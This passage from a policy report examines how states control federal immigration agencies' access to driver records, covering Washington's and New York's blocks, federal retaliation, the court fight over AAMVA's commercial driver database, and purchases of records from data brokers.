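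Even a chip that worked perfectly could not show why someone submitted a query. An officer who submitted a photo of his ex-wife would get a correctly signed result from the approved program. In Dillon's case, a signed report could have identified the model that flagged him, but it could not have shown whether the investigator looked into his denial.

### Computing, staff and delay

Computing is probably the smaller expense. The holder needs to compute each stored photo's template only once. If a template has 512 numbers of four bytes each, the templates for five million photos take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary server's memory. Comparing a new face with all of them takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, which such a server can do in well under a second. A language model that reads long case files would cost more to run.

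Careful review needs far more staff time. If two examiners each spent 15 minutes on every search, Nevada's 24 or so requests a month would take 12 hours. Florida's 8,000 would take 4,000 hours, the work of about 27 full-time examiners. A state with that volume would have to hire them, turn away weaker requests or review only some of the results.

Review also takes time that the police may not have. OpenSAFELY's checkers finish most checks in under 30 minutes, but the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) says only that most requests take fewer than seven days. The gap suggests that requests spend most of that time waiting. Researchers can tolerate a week's delay, but it could be fatal in a kidnapping. In an emergency, a DMV could use an on-call examiner and let the second review follow within a day. It should record every use of this emergency route,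 because officers who dislike waiting will be tempted to call ordinary cases urgent.

### Answering for the match

A DMV that sends out a photo can say somebody else made the match. If it runs the search itself, it has to answer for the match threshold, for error rates that differ by race, and for its examiners' mistakes. It also learns whom the police are looking for and has to keep that secret. Some drivers may object to a licensing office doing detective work, and immigrants in particular might decide not to apply for a licence.

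American law would make this responsibility hard to enforce. Drivers cannot sue a state DMV for damages under Section 1983, so moving the search there could leave the best evidence with a body that is almost impossible to sue. A Florida county sheriff does not normally share that protection, which is why Dillon's lawyers could name Gualtieri. A legislature that gave the search to its DMV could also let people sue the state for careless matches. Without such a law, a wrongly arrested driver might use the DMV's log to sue the police but have no claim against the DMV for its own errors.

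## Cutting off access, and what follows

A DMV can stop answering an agency's queries even if it cannot audit the agency and would struggle to sue it. It can impose this block without a court order or the agency's cooperation. Washington's licensing department did so when it closed ICE's DAPS accounts. But an agency that loses one route to driver records may have several others. None of the searches and demands described below required an AI model, though a block applies equally to software that feeds records to a model and to an officer typing in a plate.

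### What a state can block

A state can refuse to answer an Nlets query because of its ORI or message key. It can also leave a type of information out of its replies.

| What the state blocks | Who loses what | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ORI | One office loses every type of query | Queries under any other code |
| A message key | Every outside agency loses one type of query | Other keys, some of which return similar details |
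| A type of information, such as photos | Every outside agency loses that information | The rest of the record |

States already choose which data to share with outside agencies. Nlets offers 68 message keys, according to the UW Center for Human Rights, and only sixteen states let outside agencies check vehicle identification numbers. Four states and the District of Columbia have limited how they share licence photos.

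Blocking one office's ORI code is the most targeted option, because police in other states can still look up a speeding driver. But the state's computer will still return the record if an agent borrows another office's code or gets a colleague there to run the plate.

### Washington's blocks

Washington State cut off access in stages, and the first stage took effect later than announced. On 12 November 2025, members of Congress announced that the state had blocked ICE. State officials later told the UW Center for Human Rights that the block began on 19 November. The search that led to the Gresham arrest took place between those dates, on 16 November.

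The November block also covered only ICE's deportation branch. On 12 December the State Patrol confirmed that Homeland Security Investigations and CBP still had access. According to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, officials said in January 2026 that they had cut off Homeland Security Investigations too. The state removed CBP's ability to view licence photos, but CBP kept its access to the rest of the record.

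The state had blocked some ORI codes but left open others that served the same purpose. Immigration arrests continued to follow plate searches, and the verified total passed 400 in November 2026. The UW Center for Human Rights found that agents were submitting queries under different ORI codes, and by mid-October it had linked 38 codes to the arrests. That count includes searches made before the block, so it doesn't prove on its own that agents switched codes to avoid it. CBP codes accounted for eight of the first nine cases, so agents on many teams could keep searching as before.

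A state that blocks a code only after researchers connect it to an arrest acts too late to prevent that arrest. It could instead refuse all federal codes by default and admit only those with a demonstrated need, such as the ones border posts use to check travellers. An agent could still misuse an approved code, but the state would have far fewer codes to watch. It would also know what each code was for, so it would stand out if someone used a border post's code to look up a van outside a hardware shop in Tacoma.

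Under Washington law, the licensing department must deny further access to such information to any recipient who uses a list of vehicle owners for an unauthorised purpose. The statute refers to a "list", so ICE could argue that it does not apply to a single plate. The State Patrol has a broader reason to cut off access, because its policy allows agencies to use its system only for criminal justice, and most of the Center's first nine cases were civil arrests.

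### New York's Green Light law

New York went further in 2019 with the Green Light law, which let residents get a driving licence whatever their immigration status. The law forbids the DMV to disclose records to any agency that "primarily enforces immigration law", and names ICE and CBP as examples. Such an agency can get the records only with a court order or a warrant from a federal judge, so a warrant signed by an ICE officer is not enough.

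The DMV blocked the ORIs of both agencies. When an immigration agency requests a record, the DMV must tell the driver within three days and name the agency. Drivers in most states never learn of such a request, so they can't challenge it or ask a lawyer whether they should.

The law also covers other recipients, such as local police and data brokers. Before they get any records, they must certify that they will not use them for civil immigration purposes or pass them to an immigration agency. There is an exception for joint operations that don't enforce immigration law. Recipients must keep records of their uses for five years and let the DMV inspect them, which gives New York an audit right that the DPPA does not provide.

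The UW Center for Human Rights reports that the state warned police forces they would lose their own access if they shared the data with ICE or CBP. That is a serious threat to a local force that relies on the DMV at every traffic stop. A 2020 amendment made it a felony to disclose records in breach of the law. An officer who looks up a plate for a friend at ICE therefore risks prison, while the DPPA's only criminal penalty is a fine. State prosecutors can also bring the case themselves.

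These rules address the borrowed codes that weakened Washington's blocks, but somebody still has to discover that an officer has looked up data for another agency. If a New York officer runs a plate and reads the owner's address to an ICE agent over the phone, the DMV's log shows only an ordinary police search.

### Federal retaliation

In February 2020 DHS stopped New York residents from joining or renewing Global Entry and similar programmes, which speed approved travellers through border checks. It claimed CBP could not vet applicants properly without the state's driving records. New York sued, and two months later amended the law to let CBP see applicants' records.

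In July 2020 DHS lifted the ban, and government lawyers admitted to the court that officials had made false statements. Other states and territories also withheld driving histories from CBP, yet their residents had remained eligible. The admission helped New York's case, but by then the ban had lasted more than five months and had mostly affected travellers who had nothing to do with the DMV's decision.

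In February 2025, the Justice Department instead sued New York over the law itself. It argued that the law obstructed immigration enforcement and discriminated against the federal government. Judge Anne Nardacci dismissed the case in December 2025, finding that the government had not shown a violation of the Supremacy Clause, which puts valid federal law above state law. Other states can cite the decision, but judges elsewhere don't have to follow a district court's ruling.

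### Which states block whom

In November 2025, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota and New York were blocking ICE's access to their driver data, according to Route Fifty's *Nearly 20 Democratic states inadvertently share driver data with ICE, lawmakers say* (2025). FedScoop also listed Washington and reported that Oregon was preparing a block. The table combines these reports with later information from the University of Washington researchers and Washington state officials.

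| State | Agencies blocked | What remains open | Latest information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | ICE and CBP | Requests with a court order or a judge's warrant | January 2026 |
| Washington | ICE's deportation branch and Homeland Security Investigations | CBP queries, without licence photos | July 2026 |
| Massachusetts | ICE | CBP queries, and ICE requests with a judge's warrant | January 2026 |
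| Minnesota | ICE, for ordinary driving licence records | CBP queries, and ICE requests with a court order | January 2026 |
| Illinois | ICE | No exceptions reported | November 2025 |
| Oregon | ICE, with the block still in preparation | Not yet settled | November 2025 |

Some of these entries are more than a year old. Marcos wrote in October 2026 that many states had acted to reduce the flow of information, so the table probably omits some blocks.

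A report that a state has "blocked ICE" may also overstate what the state did. Washington's first block left out Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of ICE. HSI sent about two-thirds of the 897,230 queries that Nlets counted for ICE and HSI combined in the year to October 2025. A legislator would need the list of blocked ORIs, and the date each stopped working, to know what a state has blocked.

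Members of Congress sent the letters to the governors of 19 states, including California, Colorado, Maryland, Michigan and New Jersey. They blamed most of the inaction on ignorance, but ignorance no longer explains why a state kept the connection open after its governor received the letter.

### The case against blocking

Officials' most practical objection to cutting off access came in July 2025, when Washington's licensing department warned that if it shared no licensing information with federal agencies, residents who had crossed into Canada with an enhanced driving licence could get stuck there.

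The warning describes a total shutdown, much broader than a block on ICE. It is a better argument for keeping CBP connected, but the UW Center for Human Rights replies that New York's enhanced licences still work even though the state blocked CBP. The Center also proposes a new message key that would return only enhanced licence records. Undocumented immigrants cannot get an enhanced licence, so agents could not use the key to find them. The key would cost money to create, and the state would have to close the ordinary keys to CBP. Otherwise, agents could keep looking up plates as they do now.

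Criminal investigations are harder to separate from immigration work. In 2020 Chad Wolf, then acting head of DHS, wrote that quick access to licence and vehicle information had helped ICE identify targets, witnesses and victims. A Homeland Security Investigations agent following a suspected smuggler's car may need the owner's name within minutes. According to Biometric Update's *Democratic states face scrutiny over quiet DMV access by ICE*, the members of Congress answered that states could still share data case by case after reviewing a request.

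Case-by-case review could replace ICE's automatic access, but not automatic checks at the border, where the volume of queries is too high. The 897,230 queries from ICE and Homeland Security Investigations average about 48 a day for each state and the District of Columbia. If each review took 15 minutes, a typical state would need about 12 hours of staff time a day, plus somebody on call for emergencies. A large state would need more. Washington State, however, received about 8,000 federal queries a day in 2025, mostly from CBP, and reviewing all of them would take 2,000 hours a day.

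Officials also argue that blocks endanger officers. When the Justice Department sued New York in 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi said that officers who stop a car without access to the driver's background don't know whom they are dealing with. This is a real concern when an agent has to stop a particular car anyway. But in many of the Washington cases, agents looked up a plate to decide whether to stop the car, so without the search there might have been no stop. A DMV block also leaves the FBI's national crime database open, so an agent can still check whether a car is stolen, but can't check for warrants against an owner whose name the agent doesn't know.

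Cutting off access can also leave the state without a record of agents' searches, a drawback its supporters rarely discuss. A query through Nlets leaves an entry in the state's log, and those entries let University of Washington researchers find the arrests. If agents get the same address from a local officer or a private company instead, the state has no such entry.

### The national commercial driver database

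A state can block only the connections it controls, and states have also placed driver records in a shared national database. In the 1980s some lorry drivers held licences in several states and spread their traffic offences across those licences to keep a clean record. Congress responded in 1986 with the Commercial Driver's License Information System. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), a nonprofit whose members are the state motor vehicle agencies, has run it since 1988.

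The database holds a short *pointer record* for each of about 17 million people. The record contains a name, date of birth, sex, Social Security number and licence number, and identifies the state that holds the full file. It has no photo, so a copy would not be enough for a face search. But a model operator could easily use the Social Security numbers to link the records to tax, benefit or immigration files.

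States can lose up to 8% of certain federal highway funds if they don't take part, so withdrawing is expensive. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates lorry and bus safety, can already look up individual drivers. In 2026 it asked for everything. The sequence below comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2026), and the June and July dates come from Papers, Please!'s *DHS demands AAMVA's national commercial driver database* (2026), on a civil liberties website:

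1. On 25 June the safety agency asked AAMVA for all the records. AAMVA told the states on 23 July.
2. When AAMVA did not comply at once, DHS issued a subpoena for the same records, saying it needed them for immigration enforcement.
3. AAMVA told the government that it would give the records to the safety agency, and DHS withdrew its subpoena.
4. Nearly two dozen states objected. AAMVA then considered letting each state keep its records out of the transfer.
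5. DHS issued a new subpoena. On 11 August the safety agency gave AAMVA until 17 August to hand over the database or lose all its federal funding, including about $10 million for the database itself.

AAMVA could not protect the states by refusing, because without the funding the database would shut down and states could no longer issue or renew commercial licences. AAMVA warned that a shutdown could also stop states from issuing ordinary licences, because the systems are connected. It took no position on most of the legal questions and asked only to follow the law and keep the database running.

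The states therefore had to go to court themselves. On 13 August, 21 states and the District of Columbia sued the transport department and AAMVA, and 22 states and the District challenged the DHS subpoena, according to *States sue DOT, DHS over demands for drivers' CDLIS records* (2026) in the trucking industry publication CCJ.

### What the judge decided

On 20 August, within a day of the lawsuits, Judge Anthony Trenga blocked both demands with a temporary restraining order. It barred AAMVA from transferring the states' records and the government from punishing AAMVA or the states. On 17 September he replaced it with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues.

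Trenga's reasoning limits the DPPA's broad exception for government functions. The safety agency relied on that exception but admitted that it also wanted to share the records with DHS. Trenga wrote in his order that the exception covers an agency's own functions and does not let it "simply pass that data onto another agency". He also expected the states to succeed under the Privacy Act, partly because the agency had not given the required notice before creating a new collection of personal records.

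The government argued that it needed the data to oversee licensing and prevent fatal accidents involving drivers whom states should not have licensed. That is part of the safety agency's job. But when Trenga repeatedly pressed its lawyers at the hearing, they could not explain what a bulk copy would add to the individual searches and yearly state reviews the government already carried out. He inferred that the government wanted the files largely, and perhaps mainly, for immigration enforcement.

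Ownership helped the states as well. In its own policy from May 2026, the federal government described the pointer records as "owned by each state", and according to an earlier policy, the safety agency did not control them. Illinois, California, Maine and the District of Columbia also had contracts restricting what AAMVA could do with their data, and AAMVA acknowledged that handing over the records could breach them. The states could enforce these restrictions in court, although the restrictions did not stop the demand.

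The restraining order protected only the records of the states that had sued, leaving the others to rely on AAMVA. The ruling on the DPPA was also limited, because it concerned an agency that wanted records partly for somebody else. DHS could argue that immigration enforcement is its own function, so the exception applies to its subpoena. In the separate case over that subpoena, Trenga paused it on 14 August and on 20 August extended AAMVA's time to respond.

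The government appealed the injunction to the Fourth Circuit on 8 October and asked for a stay, which would suspend the injunction during the appeal, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Unlawful Demand for Commercial Driver License Data* (2026). Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Pause Order Blocking Demand For Driver Data* reported that the government argues the district court probably lacked jurisdiction to hear the case. Trenga had rejected that argument in August. If the appeals court disagrees with him on jurisdiction, the states could lose the injunction without any ruling on whether the demand was lawful.

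Drivers were not parties to the case at first. On 1 September the American Federation of Teachers, whose members include school bus drivers, asked to join it. The union argued that states have interests of their own, such as keeping federal funds, and might not always defend the people in the database.

### California's larger transfer

The dispute matters beyond commercial drivers because California plans to send AAMVA information on all its nearly 30 million licence holders by 2027. Fry and Johnson (2026) reported in the news outlet CalMatters that legislators approved the sharing because they feared airports and federal buildings would stop accepting California licences. Critics warned that the sharing could expose more than a million people to immigration enforcement.

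The legislators did not know that the federal government was already demanding commercial drivers' records from AAMVA. California's DMV learned of the demand ten days after the governor signed the bill. Ed Hasbrouck of the Identity Project, a civil liberties group, told Fry and Johnson that AAMVA's conduct gave the state "compelling reasons" not to trust it with the larger set of records.

Papers, Please! reported that AAMVA stores the pointer records for ordinary and commercial licences in the same database, and urged states to withdraw before DHS demands the rest. It also warned that a future subpoena might forbid AAMVA to tell the states, which would keep them from suing in time. AAMVA took four weeks to tell the states about the June request. A state that shares records through an intermediary should at least require it to report any bulk demand within a day or two and to promise not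 to comply until the state has had a chance to go to court. A gag order could override the promise of notice, so the surest protection is to send the intermediary fewer records.

### Other agencies and data brokers

An agency can also get driver information through another part of the government. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) runs SAVE, the citizenship-checking system that DHS plans to connect to Nlets. USCIS officials called Nlets a "simpler solution" than connecting to 50 state databases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. USCIS would have its own codes, so a state that had blocked only ICE's and CBP's codes would still answer queries from USCIS.

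ICE can buy the information without a state's cooperation. It has paid companies such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters for searches of databases that combine addresses, phone numbers and vehicle records from many sources. The UW Center for Human Rights notes that Nlets itself connects users to the records of private companies, which it has not named.

States supply some of this market, as Minnesota does with its bulk subscriptions, and the DPPA lets data companies resell the records to government agencies for official functions. If a state blocks ICE's codes but sells its records without restrictions, ICE can still buy them from those companies. A state can forbid resale for immigration enforcement in its contracts, as Washington does, or require every buyer to certify how it will use the records, as New York does.

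Brokers can only partly replace a live query. Their records may be out of date, and the DPPA's limits make licence photos harder to buy. But a broker may have got a driver's current address from a phone company or a loan application, and no DMV contract covers that copy.
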